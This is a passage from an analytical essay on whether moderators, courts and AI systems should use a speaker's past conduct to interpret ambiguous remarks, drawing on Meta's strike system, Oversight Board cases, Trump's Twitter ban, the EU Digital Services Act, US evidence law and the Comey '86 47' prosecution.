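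Informed reading can then produce fewer errors. In an invented example, members of a community and outsiders each post 100 remarks containing the same slur, and 10 of the members' remarks and 90 of the outsiders' are hostile. A blind reader gives every remark a 50% chance of being hostile. A platform that removes remarks at 50% or above would take down all 200, including 100 harmless ones, 90 of them by members of the community that the rule against slurs is meant to protect. An informed reader gives the members' remarks a 10% chance and the outsiders' 90%. The platform would then remove only 10 harmless remarks, all by outsiders, but it would leave up 10 hostile ones by members.

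The 10 hostile remarks matter because members of a community can use its own slur to insult each other. In Chance and colleagues' data, annotators who considered a post derogatory tended to want it reported regardless of who wrote it, though the sample was too small to make this statistically reliable. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which background counts for little once the words are nearly explicit.

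The harder problem is finding out who is a member. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) built a system that uses signals about a post's author, assuming that LGBTQ+ people are more likely to use certain slurs in a reclaimed way. On Italian and Spanish posts, it did about as well as a strong standard classifier, so the signals brought no clear gain. LGBTQ+ may also be too broad a category. A trans person interviewed by Chance and colleagues did not feel entitled to use the f-slur, regarding it as a term that gay men had reclaimed.

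Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to improve moderation, because doing so supports surveillance. Such information can also hurt the person it describes. One interviewee said that Facebook Marketplace had removed their account because their bio contained the word "trans". Guessing also fails people who keep their sexuality private, since a system that sees no sign of membership will read them as outsiders. To avoid being misread when talking to their friends, they would have to disclose their sexuality to a company.

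A speaker's past use of a word is often better evidence of what they mean than their group membership. If someone has greeted the same few friends with a slur for two years and the friends reply in kind, a platform can conclude that the next greeting is probably friendly without deciding what group anyone belongs to. Because this evidence is about the individual, it can also count against a group member who uses the word to harass someone. A new user has no such history, so the platform must rely on the words, the replies and a guess about the typical speaker.

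*Policy Over Purpose* recommends that human reviewers, not automated systems, judge remarks whose meaning depends on the speaker's identity. A reviewer from the speaker's community would recognize uses that an outsider would miss. But annotators from the same community often disagreed, so the platform should ask several members. If they split evenly on whether a post is an insult, the platform has little basis for punishing its author.

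## How platforms use an account's record

When a platform can't tell what a post means, it can look up what the author has done before. Meta's written rules mostly reserve that information for a later step. A moderator, human or AI, first decides whether the post breaks a rule, and the account's record then helps determine any penalty. Supporters of blind reading can accept this arrangement because the record doesn't affect how the post is interpreted.

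According to the Oversight Board, when Meta removes a post it may also add a strike to the account, depending on the context and how serious the violation was. Meta doesn't add a strike for most violations if the post is more than 90 days old, or for severe violations if it is more than four years old. The first strike usually leads only to a warning. Later strikes lead to restrictions, and Meta disables the account when it reaches a set number. Severe strikes have a separate limit. All strikes expire after a year.

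Meta can also disable an account for a single violation if it is sufficiently "egregious", such as posting child sexual exploitation material or creating a genuine risk of physical harm. Staff decide these cases individually and consider "user behavior and recent activity".

In principle, a resident with three old strikes gets the same reading of "Someone should deal with him on Friday" as a neighbour with none, and the strikes matter only if the post is found to be a violation. In practice, whether the strikes affect the reading depends on what the reviewer can see. When users report a whole account, Meta's reviewers assess its name, profile picture, strike history and a few recent posts together. A reviewer who has just read a list of violations will probably find the next vague sentence more sinister.

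### Veiled threats

Meta's test for veiled threats combines a threat signal with a contextual signal, and neither list of signals mentions the author's record. Meta's wider policy leaves more room to consider it. The company removes threats of serious injury against public figures only when they are credible, and it may use "additional information" to judge credibility. Its examples are a person's public visibility and the risks to their physical safety, which seem to describe the target, but the policy doesn't rule out considering the author's past.

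In 2020 Meta removed a post from a Facebook group that appeared to be for Muslims in India, reading it as a veiled threat. The post described a sword leaving its scabbard if people spoke against the prophet, and referred to the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Oversight Board overturned the removal in February 2021 and recommended that Meta publish its criteria for veiled threats, which should consider the author's intent and identity as well as the audience and the wider context. According to Meta's *Case on a veiled threat based on religious beliefs*, the company agreed to publish criteria but said it would leave out the author's identity and the full audience because it did not directly use them to assess veiled threats.

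The Board had just restored a post, so it presumably expected such information to clear some speakers as well as incriminate others. Meta's refusal is also incomplete. The company relies on outside partners to warn it when a post could lead to violence, and it acknowledged that those partners might consider who the speaker is. Its current policy still lists "local context or expertise" as a contextual signal. A speaker's reputation can therefore affect Meta's reading through a partner's advice, and the person appealing may never learn that it did.

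According to The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying “Antifa”* (2026), internal documents show that Meta treats a post containing the word "antifa" as a potential violation if it also contains a "content-level threat signal". These signals include plans to bring a weapon to an event, but also military language and references to historic wars. The rule doesn't depend on the account's record. Instead, Meta uses one word as a rough sign of what sort of person is speaking, so a historian who compares today's movement with the Second World War could have a post flagged. Checking users' earlier posts would mostly help them in such cases.

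### The Oversight Board's first account case

The ban on the Instagram account that targeted a journalist shows what a record can add when the posts themselves are bad enough. Meta disabled the account, which had more than 70,000 followers, in 2025, then referred five posts from December 2024 to July 2025 to the Board and asked whether the ban was right. Three were about the journalist: the two bullseye images and the "whore" post, which also accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. The fourth used an anti-gay slur against politicians. The fifth showed a couple on public transport who appeared to be having oral sex, claimed they belonged to a religious minority, and called for their deportation. The account holder said this had happened in his own country, but the Board's research found that it had not.

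When Meta's internal experts reviewed the account, its strikes were close to the limit for automatic removal but still below it. Meta disabled the account by the second route, because it judged that the bullseyes threatened the life of a named person. It also relied on a year of violations across six policies, during which it had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. Meta also disabled other accounts linked to the same user.

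On 4 June 2026 the Board upheld the ban and the removal of all five posts. It treated the bullseyes as threats because of what they showed. The Board has protected figurative violent language in earlier cases about a Japanese prime minister and an Iranian protest slogan, but it found no sign of such language here. It then used the account's earlier behaviour to judge whether a permanent ban was proportionate. It called that behaviour "relevant, albeit not dispositive", meaning that it counted but didn't decide the case. The Board concluded from the number of strikes that warnings had not worked.

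Information about the man did affect the Board's finding that the threats were credible and imminent, a step between interpreting the posts and deciding the sanction. The journalist's statement, including details the Board withheld for her safety, supported that finding. The Board admitted that Meta might not have had those details when the posts went up, though Meta could have asked for them once she complained.

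The strikes support a weaker inference than the Board suggested. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts. The ten restrictions only stopped the user from broadcasting live, a feature that requires more than 1,000 followers and that many people never use. The Board itself doubted that this deters someone whose violations are ordinary posts. It also found that Meta had dealt with several of the violations during the final review of the account, so he had no earlier warnings about those to ignore. The record shows that he broke many rules, but Meta never tested whether he would have carried on after losing the ability to post for a month.

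The threats alone were enough to justify the ban, even without the strikes. The Board was more troubled by how Meta runs the system for everybody else. It had received more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who didn't understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Some described appeals that failed within moments. The Board found that Meta's pages contradict each other on whether a 30-day restriction on creating content comes after five strikes or ten. Meta doesn't publish every restriction it can apply on Instagram. The phrase "user behavior and recent activity" is so broad that two reviewers could reach different results on the same facts. For the worst violations, Meta can only ban the account permanently or leave it to the usual strike system, though a long but temporary suspension would sometimes be fairer.

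The case was a pilot, so the Board issued guiding principles for the industry instead of formal recommendations. Under these principles, users should be able to see and download their list of violations, and every notice should name the rule, the penalty and the way to appeal. Platforms should disclose what part automation or a government request played. An appeal should let the user give written reasons, perhaps with a tag such as "it's satire". The Board says an appeal achieves nothing if the platform puts the same decision through the same automated process. It welcomes AI that makes reviews more accurate and takes the user's explanation into account, but wants human review to have priority in borderline cases, above all where one violation can end an account.

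One of the principles could make errors worse. The Board wants platforms to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence, including the source of the threat and relevant events elsewhere. This would help a target whose stalker moves from site to site. But if one platform mistakes a joke for a threat and three others log its warning, a later reader will find four records of a threat that nobody made. The warnings would need to include the original words so that each platform could judge them.

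The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), published on 2 December, describes a new case with the opposite situation, an Instagram account that had posted nothing except its profile picture. The picture was a historic photograph of Horia Sima, a leader of Romania's fascist Iron Guard, and the wartime dictator Ion Antonescu. The account's name included a racial slur and a reference to Jewish people, and its description had two lightning-strike emojis. Meta said it would have removed the photograph if it had been an ordinary post. As a profile picture, it also described the account's "identity and purpose", so Meta disabled the account. Meta's reading seems fair given the picture, name and emojis together. But Meta says a single such element can sometimes be enough, and a profile picture alone is weaker evidence of what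 somebody intends to do.

### Two tweets in January 2021

Twitter's ban of Donald Trump over two ambiguous tweets relied far more on their setting and audience than on his number of past violations. He posted them on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol. The first said that the 75 million "great American Patriots" who had voted for him would have "a GIANT VOICE long into the future", and that nobody would disrespect them or treat them unfairly. The second said that he would not attend the inauguration on 20 January. Out of context, they read as a boast and a notice about his schedule.

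Twitter (2021) permanently banned Trump the same day and published its reasons. It judged the tweets under its policy against glorifying violence and said they "must be read in the context of broader events", how different audiences could use the president's statements, and "the pattern of behavior from this account in recent weeks". It then listed five factors, which ZDNet reprinted in *Twitter permanently suspends President Trump's account*.

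1. Supporters were taking his absence from the inauguration as confirmation that the election was illegitimate, and as a retreat from an earlier promise of an "orderly transition", which his deputy chief of staff had tweeted.
2. The announcement could tell people who were considering violence that the inauguration was a "safe" target, since he would not be there.
3. Readers were interpreting "American Patriots" as support for those who had committed violence at the Capitol.
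4. Readers took the "GIANT VOICE" sentence to mean, in words that The Week's *Twitter permanently suspends Trump's account* quotes, that he would "support, empower, and shield" those who believed he had won.
5. Plans for more armed protests were already circulating, including a proposed second attack on the Capitol on 17 January.

Trump's earlier conduct hardly appears in this list. Twitter cited a pattern of behaviour, but the only earlier statement among the factors is an aide's promise of an orderly transition. The other factors concern events and how people were reacting. The speaker still mattered, because Trump's office and following gave the words their effect. If an ordinary voter had announced that they were skipping the inauguration, nobody would have called the event a safe target.

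Under the policy, Twitter had to judge whether the tweets were likely to inspire violence, so it never had to decide what Trump was trying to say. The likelihood of violence is a reasonable ground for taking a post down in an emergency, since a remark that sets off a second riot does the same damage whatever its author meant. It is a weaker ground for punishing the author permanently, because the author's guilt then depends on how the most excitable readers react. Twitter's defenders can answer that a president, two days after a riot by his supporters, knows how they will take his words.

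Twitter's staff had first reached a different conclusion. In internal messages that the journalist Bari Weiss later published, one employee thought it "pretty clear" that the patriots were Trump's voters and not the rioters. Anika Navaroli, a policy official, wrote that she was not seeing "clear or coded incitement", according to The Free Press. The Washington Examiner reports that the company found its justification only after executives pushed moderators to look for "coded" language. These employees also knew about the riot, but they seem to have considered what Trump meant, while the published reasons relied on how his audience understood him.

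Trump's record still affected the sanction. Two days before the ban, Twitter had warned that further violations could lead to one, and The Washington Times (2022) describes employees arguing that the tweets were his final strike. If one more violation means a ban, and many employees already want the ban, they will be much more suspicious of a tweet that would otherwise pass. Twitter could have avoided this by openly banning him for what he had posted before and during the riot. Nobody would then have needed to find a hidden meaning in a tweet about his schedule.

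### The four factors in European law

The EU's Digital Services Act makes some suspensions compulsory. Under Article 23, in the text from the Council of the European Union (2022), platforms must suspend users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content", for a reasonable period and after a warning. Before doing so they must look at the individual case and consider at least four things:

- how many such items the user posted in a given period
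- what share of everything the user posted in that period these items made up
- how serious the misuse was, including the nature of the content and its consequences
- what the user intended, where the platform can identify it

The second factor includes the harmless posts that a list of strikes leaves out, so one illegal threat counts for less if its author has also posted fifty ordinary complaints. The law gives no formula for weighing the factors. Intention is one of them, but the law sensibly recognizes that a platform may be unable to determine it.

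Article 23 requires suspension only for "manifestly" illegal content. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, limits that term to content whose illegality is evident to a layperson "without any substantive analysis". A remark that a reasonable reader could take as a call to vote fails that test, and so do ten such remarks, so an EU platform can't add up a series of doubtful posts and conclude that Article 23 obliges it to suspend the author. The Act still allows the platform to suspend the author under its own terms, but those terms must explain the policy on misuse clearly and give examples of what the platform considers.

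Article 23 applies the same four factors to people who keep submitting manifestly unfounded reports. This matters for veiled threats because, under Meta's test, a report from the target can be the signal that makes a coded remark a violation. If an official reports every critic as a threat, the official's own record should be considered too.

### When the record is wrong

All these rules assume that a user with a strike broke a rule. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 users, 5% of whom post threats, and the platform has given a strike to every user who does. Past moderators misread the second group's way of talking more often, so they also wrongly gave strikes to 10% of its harmless users, compared with 2% in the first group.

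| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Real violators, all struck | 500 | 500 |
| Harmless users, wrongly struck | 190 | 950 |
| All struck users | 690 | 1,450 |
| Chance that a struck user is a real violator | 72% | 34% |

The two groups behave identically, and a strike looks the same in every file. But nearly two-thirds of the people with a strike in the second group did nothing wrong.

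The error carries over into the prior. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that an ambiguous remark about the official has a 20% prior probability of being a threat if its author really has made threats, and 1% otherwise. For a struck user, the correct prior is a weighted average of the two, about 15% in the first group and 8% in the second. The remark "deal with him" has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the probabilities to about 41% and 25%. A platform that treats every strike as correct gets 50% for both groups, which is 9 points too high for the first and 25 points too high for the second. If it corrects for the average error across both groups, it gets about 30%, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

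Giving strikes a different weight in each group would correct the calculation, but the platform would have to sort its users into groups. The platform would do better to have people who know how each community talks review a sample of old strikes and clear any that were wrong.

The damage grows when old strikes help produce new ones. Suppose every user posts two more ambiguous remarks, one after the other. The real violators keep making threats and the platform keeps catching them. A reader who sees a strike on file is three times as likely to misread a harmless remark, so the error rate for harmless users with a strike rises from 2% to 6% in the first group and from 10% to 30% in the second. The table shows how many harmless users have received a strike for every remark so far.

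| Strikes in a row | First group | Second group | Second group, if the reader can't see old strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 950 | 950 |
| 2 | 11 | 285 | 95 |
| 3 | about 1 | 86 | about 10 |

If three strikes mean a ban, the platform bans 501 accounts in the first group, one of which belongs to a harmless person, and 586 in the second, about 15% of which do. The second group's error rate starts out five times as high as the first's, but its rate of wrongful bans is about 125 times as high. The gap would be that wide even without the loop, because the error rates multiply with each strike. The loop makes the bans nine times as common in both groups.

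The platform would not find the problem in its own statistics. If it checked whether strikes are a useful warning sign, it would find that harmless users in the second group who have one strike get a second 30% of the time, while those with none get a first 10% of the time. None of these users has violated anything, so the difference measures only how the reader reacts to the file, even though it looks as if a strike triples the risk of a violation. A classifier trained on past strikes would learn the same reaction.

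Hiding the strikes from whoever reads the post brings the second group's figures down to those in the last column. It does nothing about the 950 original mistakes, and it reduces accuracy somewhat, since a strike still provides some information. The resident's earlier posts provide more, and a reader can check them. Meta's one-year limit on strikes also helps, because a mistaken strike eventually stops counting. When a successful appeal deletes a strike, the platform should also reopen any later decision in which a moderator saw that strike.

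### Getting a mistake off the record

All of this depends on people being able to discover and challenge errors. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta sent a refusal that ended, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Athenia Rodney, who has run JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only when the *New York Times* intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking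 Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals.

Meta replies that its older tools made these decisions and that the newer AI makes fewer mistakes than its staff. That may well be true, but it doesn't help someone whose strike came from the older tools, because the newer AI inherits the errors already in the account's record.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain about a platform's decision and requires human review of complaints where the platform uses automated tools. Before suspending a user for misuse, the platform should send a warning that gives the reasons for the possible suspension and explains how to contest it. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decisions don't bind the platform. None of these rights guarantees that the person reviewing an ambiguous remark will look at it afresh. To ensure that,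 the platform would have to show the reviewer the post, its context and the user's explanation before showing the strike history.

### What a chatbot may infer from earlier messages

A chatbot faces a smaller version of the same question when a request could be innocent or dangerous, and developers' published rules do let the user's earlier remarks change the reading. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives the example of someone who asks how to whittle a knife. Claude should explain, but if the person says they want the knife to kill their sister, it should refuse. It may then stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user says they were joking. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the equivalent document for its models, likewise has them refuse once a user has indicated an illegal purpose, even when they would normally give the help requested.

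When an account has no relevant history, the constitution suggests imagining the same message sent by many different people and choosing the response that would work best across all of them. This method ignores who sent the message and starts from a sensible assumption about what most senders want, since almost everyone who asks about whittling, for example, wants to whittle.

The knife example is an extreme case of informed reading. A hobbyist and a would-be killer are about equally likely to ask how to whittle a knife, so the request has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and all the suspicion comes from the earlier message. The same reasoning would be hard to defend for a ban. It is easier to accept for a refusal because the user wrote the earlier message minutes before, about the same knife, and a wrong refusal does a hobbyist very little harm. Staying wary after "I was joking" also makes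 sense, since people say that whether or not it's true.

If a model has no memory of earlier conversations, the user can see everything it is relying on and can usually escape a misreading by starting a new conversation. Someone who meant a threat can escape the same way. If the developer lets the model remember earlier conversations, that person can no longer do this, but a user who was misread gets something much like a strike, with no notice, expiry date or appeal unless the developer adds them.

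## When courts admit a speaker's past words

Rule 404 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars evidence of another crime, wrong or act if its purpose is to establish someone's character and so suggest that they acted in line with it this time. A judge may still admit the same evidence for another purpose, such as proving motive, intent, plan, knowledge or the absence of a mistake. A prosecutor who wants to use a defendant's other acts in this way must normally give written notice before the trial and explain what the evidence would prove.

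Suppose prosecutors charge the resident over "Someone should deal with him on Friday." They may not argue that because he threatened a neighbour six years ago, he is a threatening person and was probably making a threat here too. But they could offer Tuesday's photograph of the official's front door as evidence of a plan. If the resident had told a friend that "deal with" was a private phrase for a beating, that message would be evidence of intent. If the police had warned him that the same phrase terrified the official last time, the warning would show that he knew how the official would take it.

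Rule 404 governs the reasoning that connects all of this speaker history to the charge, and it is hard to enforce. "The resident meant a threat last time, so the resident meant one this time" is a character argument, though it sounds like one about intent, because it works only if people who make one threat tend to make more. In *United States v. Gomez* (2014), the federal appeals court in Chicago told prosecutors to offer a chain of reasoning that doesn't depend on character at any point. Even then, a judge can exclude the evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

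Under *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), there must also be enough evidence for a jury to find that the defendant more likely than not committed the earlier act. This standard is low, but it would be hard to meet with a platform's strike on a user's account unless the platform could produce the post.

### Why the past "weighs too much"

The usual explanation for the ban comes from *Michelson v. United States* (1948). A jury convicted Michelson of bribing a federal revenue agent, although he said the agent had pressed him into paying. At trial, he called witnesses to his good reputation, and the prosecutor asked them whether they had heard about his arrest 27 years earlier for receiving stolen goods. The Supreme Court allowed the question because a defendant who brings up his own reputation lets the prosecutor test it. Justice Robert Jackson also explained why a prosecutor may not raise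 the subject first. He wrote that character is relevant but is said to "weigh too much with the jury", who may prejudge a person with a bad record and deny them a fair chance to answer the particular charge.

Jackson conceded the main point of those who favour informed reading, that the past is evidence. In terms of Bayes' rule, he worried that jurors would multiply the odds by more than the past justifies. Jurors never disclose what weight they gave it, so a judge can't correct them. A platform could, in principle, avoid this problem by multiplying the odds by a fixed number tested on real cases, such as 5 for a year-old threat, however vivid that threat was.

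Whether this answers Jackson's worry depends on how the factor is applied. A separate program will apply it exactly. Putting the old posts in a language model's prompt with a note to give them little weight is much less reliable, since the models that Vallejo Vera and Driggers tested still responded to party names after being told to disregard them. Judges give juries the same kind of instruction. A year after *Michelson*, in *Krulewitch v. United States*, Jackson called the belief that such instructions cure prejudice an "unmitigated fiction".

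The second half of his explanation holds even if the arithmetic is perfect. If the resident's past is part of the case, the resident must answer for both Friday's post and a quarrel from six years ago, perhaps without the messages that would explain the quarrel. The resident can still rebut the charge, but starts from a 50% probability of a threat instead of 4%, so an explanation that would be enough from someone else may not be enough from the resident.

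In England and Wales, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 lets prosecutors use past convictions to show a propensity to commit the kind of offence charged, unless this would make the trial unfair. The Court of Appeal warned in *R v Hanson* (2005) against using them to bolster a weak case, and an ambiguous remark with no other evidence against the speaker is a weak case. US law relaxes its ban on using past conduct to show propensity in sexual assault cases, and Rule 404, which contains the ban, doesn't apply when a judge issues a search warrant, decides on bail or passes sentence. Supporters of informed reading can fairly say that courts routinely use people's pasts, though courts are most reluctant to do so when deciding whether the person committed the offence.

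### What makes a remark a true threat

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most violent-sounding speech, but not true threats, which are statements that seriously convey that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), a young man at a protest said that if the army ever gave him a gun, the first person he wanted in his sights was President Lyndon Johnson. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and, as the legal publication Lawfare recounts, called the remark "political hyperbole". The Court didn't need to know anything about his past because it relied on the context: he was speaking at a political rally, his statement was conditional, and the listeners laughed.

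*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) shows how much a speaker's earlier words can matter. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages over two years to a singer he had never met. She blocked him repeatedly, and he opened new accounts. Some messages were openly hostile, while others, such as "Good morning sweetheart", would be harmless from a friend. One asked whether she had been in a white Jeep. On its own, that is an idle question, but after hundreds of messages from a stranger she kept blocking, it suggests he was following her.

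In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the state courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the defendant's messages threatening. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough to convict him. Whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, but the speaker can be punished only if he was at least reckless, meaning he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. The majority feared that without this requirement, people would avoid saying lawful things in case a jury misunderstood them.

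A speaker's past can help to establish what a message conveys to its recipient and what the speaker understood, which are the two parts of the test. Earlier messages to the same person help to establish what the latest one conveys to them, and the blocked accounts help to show that Counterman knew his messages were unwelcome. A record of threatening somebody else is weak evidence on either part. Under the same distinction, a platform could hide a frightening post to protect the target without deciding what the author understood, but it should consider the author's awareness before banning the account.

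### Seashells on a beach

On 15 May 2025 James Comey, whom President Trump had fired as FBI director in 2017, photographed shells that formed "8647" on a North Carolina beach and posted the picture on Instagram with the caption "Cool shell formation on my beach walk." Trump is the 47th president. Tucker (2026) reports in *'No serious dispute' that Comey's seashell post could be read* that Merriam-Webster defines "86" as to throw out, to get rid of or to refuse service to. Others said it meant to kill. Comey took the picture down about three hours later and wrote that he hadn't realized "some folks associate those numbers with violence". He told MSNBC that he had thought the shells were a "clever way to express a political viewpoint", according to Axios' *James Comey indicted again, this time over "86 47" photo* (2026).

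The next morning, the Secret Service, which protects the president, told agents to treat "8647" by itself as possible coded language for killing Trump. It withdrew the instruction less than thirteen hours later. A senior official wrote that agents couldn't be expected to document every use and would go back to looking for incitement or threatening language alongside the number. Parloff (2026), in *The FBI proved Comey's innocence. The DOJ indicted anyway*, also reports that Comey's lawyers later counted more than 200,000 products bearing "8645", "8646" or "8647" offered on Amazon since 2017. Amazon had received no complaints or police inquiries about any of them. A phrase that so many people use to complain about a president is very weak evidence that any one of them wants him dead.

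Prosecutors therefore had to rely on who Comey was to show that the number he posted was a threat. Trump had already argued on television that "a child knows what that meant" and that an FBI director certainly would. Investigators said that "86" was Mafia slang for killing and that Comey had heard it while prosecuting the Gambino crime family, whose trial he led in 1993.

Rule 404 would allow an argument of this kind because it concerns knowledge, not character. A recording of a gangster telling Comey he had "86'd" a rival would make the denial very hard to believe. But according to Parloff, a search of the FBI's database was inconclusive, and neither the Gambino case file nor 36 trial transcripts contained anything relevant. On 28 April 2026, the day after the searchers reached the 36th transcript, a grand jury indicted Comey on two counts of threatening the president. The charges carry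 up to ten years in prison, and the public version of the indictment cites no evidence except the post, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The search continued after the indictment. A retired agent who had worked on the Gambino case said he had never understood "86" to mean killing. Salvatore Gravano, a Gambino underboss turned government witness, said it did mean that to gangsters and that Comey must have known. But he also said gangsters avoided such terms in front of law enforcement, which would explain why the files were empty and also make it less likely that Comey had heard it. Gravano recommended asking John Gleeson, a former Mafia prosecutor and judge. Gleeson instead offered to help the defence, saying that the usual word in his experience was "whack" and that the theory was "preposterous".

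Without proof of what Comey himself had heard, the theory rests on what a person with his career would know. John Fishwick, a former US attorney, expected this argument from the start, according to PBS's *Comey appears in court in Trump threat case*. But the examples of people with similar careers support the defence. Gleeson didn't know the slang. Rudolph Giuliani, whose office convicted the heads of New York's Mafia families in the 1980s, told Newsmax that he hadn't known what "86 47" meant until "my boys told me", although he had also claimed on his podcast that it came up in Comey's cases.

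Information about a speaker can give a reader a reason for an interpretation they already preferred. The Mafia story probably did this for one witness, an estranged acquaintance of the Comeys whom the court papers call "Person-1". Person-1 told agents that they first thought of a restaurant running out of a dish, then reasoned that Comey must have known the gangster meaning because Giuliani had said so on the podcast. But five days before that podcast, Person-1 had texted Comey's wife that the post was "a call for violence". Person-1 also told agents they hoped Comey would go to jail.

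Parloff considers the prosecution vindictive, and most of these details come from papers the defence filed, though many of those are the government's own emails and interview reports. Prosecutors dispute the conclusion and say that no government theory "was disproved at that time, or now".

### Asking a chatbot what "86" means

FBI agents also put the question to AI. Parloff and Lybrand, in *New Secret Service emails reveal how case was built against James Comey*, both report that investigators consulted ChatGPT, and Parloff says they also used Google's AI. He says the FBI made the queries around the time of the interviews in May 2026, after the indictment. The Secret Service's inquiry had ended a year earlier.

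The agents asked whether "86" had ever been used to mean killing. One tool answered yes, "though this is far from its most common usage", citing two slang dictionaries for the violent sense. It also repeated a popular story that the number came from gangsters burying bodies "8 miles out and 6 feet under", and called it an urban legend. According to ABA Journal's *Feds relied on accounts from famed mobster, TV actress*, Comey's lawyers said the tool had called the whole Mafia theory an urban legend, but the answer Parloff quotes applies that label only to the story of the number's origin.

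The chatbot's answer was sensible, but asking whether the term had ever meant killing was a poor question, because almost any common slang term for removal has meant that to somebody at some time. The relevant questions were how often people who post "86 47" mean it that way, and whether Comey knew that anyone did. The chatbot could make a rough guess at the first from general usage, and its guess favoured the defence, but it had no information about the second. An investigator or moderator who asks only whether a violent meaning exists will get a yes for thousands of harmless remarks.

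### The novel and the "objective viewer"

Prosecutors did use Comey's own novel against him. *FDR Drive*, due out five days after the post, is about a prosecutor pursuing a far-right podcaster whose fans attack his enemies after he names them and suggests that "something should be done" about them. One character explains "stochastic terrorism", in which a leader stirs up followers so that violence becomes likely, although nobody can predict who will commit it. The government's August 2026 filing, which Cushing and Masnick quote at length in *true threats*, borrows the character's words to describe "a charismatic leader named James Comey" posting a coded message to his followers.

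The novel has some value as evidence of knowledge, because it shows that Comey had thought about how a famous person's vague words can lead to violence. The podcaster's phrase resembles "Someone should deal with him on Friday." But to see that danger in "86 47", Comey would have had to know that some people take "86" to mean kill, and a lecture on stochastic terrorism is no evidence that he did. The book also presents the podcaster as the villain, and a man who writes a thriller condemning this conduct seems, if anything, a little less likely to engage in it. The theory fits the charges badly too, because Comey is charged with making a threat himself. Encouraging other people to attack someone is incitement, for which US law has a separate and demanding test.

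A text message from the same afternoon is better evidence. At 3:12 pm, Comey's wife sent him a screenshot that defined "86" as getting rid of something or refusing service, often in restaurants and bars. He posted the photograph two minutes later. Prosecutors also cite the message, and treat "get rid of" as a euphemism for "kill". But the screenshot shows what Comey had just read about the number, before anyone had accused him of anything, and its definition doesn't mention killing.

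According to Tucker, the government's central claim is that nobody can seriously dispute that "an objective viewer" *could* take the post to mean "Kill President Trump". The indictment goes further and alleges that a reasonable recipient who knew the circumstances *would* interpret it as a serious expression of an intent to do harm. The difference matters because if "could" were enough, any remark with one violent meaning among several would count as a threat, and the resident would be guilty no matter how the town was voting on Friday.

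The government's argument about Comey's state of mind has a similar gap. In its filing, the government says he acted "at least recklessly", which is the minimum the Constitution requires. But Parloff points out that both charges require proof that Comey acted "knowingly and willfully". Prosecutors would have to show that he meant to threaten the president, not just that he ignored a risk of being misunderstood.

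In July, Comey asked the court to dismiss the case. His lawyers argued that even if the slogan could suggest violence, a reasonable observer would take the post as "mere political hyperbole", according to PBS's *Comey says seashells post was political speech, not a threat*. Washington Examiner's *Judge allows Comey to delay '86 47' seashells trial* (2026) reported that the judge had moved the trial to 21 October in May. The trial had still not begun on 23 October, when Bower, Columbus and Roberts, in *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case* (2026), described two pending motions that could expose the investigation to scrutiny before any trial. Roberts thought the case "may well go to trial".

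### What an automated reader would have to show

Rule 404 doesn't bind platforms or schools, but they can easily apply its main requirement. For each old post that a model uses, the system should state what the post proves about the current remark, without relying on a claim about what kind of person the author is. "The author posted a photo of the official's front door on Tuesday, which suggests a plan to go there" meets this requirement, but "The author is an aggressive person" does not. "The author has three strikes" also fails, unless somebody can explain how those three violations bear on what "deal with" means.

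The speaker also needs to see what the system used, and the Comey case suggests that this should include searches that found nothing. His lawyers accuse the FBI of leaving its unsuccessful searches for "86" out of its warrant applications, though the government denies acting dishonestly. An AI could make the same omission without being dishonest. Suppose it searches the resident's old posts for "deal with" and finds 40 harmless uses and one hostile one. If it passes only the hostile one to the model that judges Friday's post, that model will be working from a selection nobody could defend in court. The log should contain all 41 uses, or at least the count.

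Platforms already promise notice and appeals, with mixed results, but some explanations from speakers are better evidence than others. A bare denial is weak evidence, because someone who meant a threat would deny it too. Suppose the informed reading gives a 50% probability that the resident meant a threat, and the resident then produces a message, sent to a friend an hour before the post, about getting neighbours out to vote. If half of harmless speakers could produce such a message, but only one in twenty of those who meant a threat could, the probability drops to about 9%. Comey's 3:12 text is evidence of this kind, and its timing makes it valuable because a message sent before the accusation is unlikely to be an excuse made up in response. Federal courts follow similar reasoning when a lawyer accuses a witness of making up a story. Under *Tome v. United States* (1995), an earlier matching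 statement counts as proof only if the witness made it before having a motive to lie.

It would also help to follow the courts' approach to good character, which lets defendants in criminal trials decide whether to bring their own character into the case. A platform could likewise leave general information about the author out of its reading unless the author asked for it to be considered. The satirical columnist could then submit two years of columns about flooding the council chamber, and the platform could check whether the rest of the account supported the claim. *Michelson* shows the risk of this choice, since someone who asks to be judged on their past has to accept scrutiny of all of it.

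Going through all this for every flagged post would be impractical, and the law doesn't require it at every stage. A judge considering a search warrant may take a suspect's record into account, and a platform could reasonably use a speaker's past to choose which remarks a human reviews. The reviewer must then avoid counting that past a second time. Suppose a moderator sees only remarks from people who have threatened this official before, and knows that one in five of these remarks is a threat. That 20% already takes the earlier threat into account. If the moderator finds the earlier threat in the file and multiplies the odds by 25 again, then after weighing the ambiguous words they will put the probability at 96% instead of the correct 50%.

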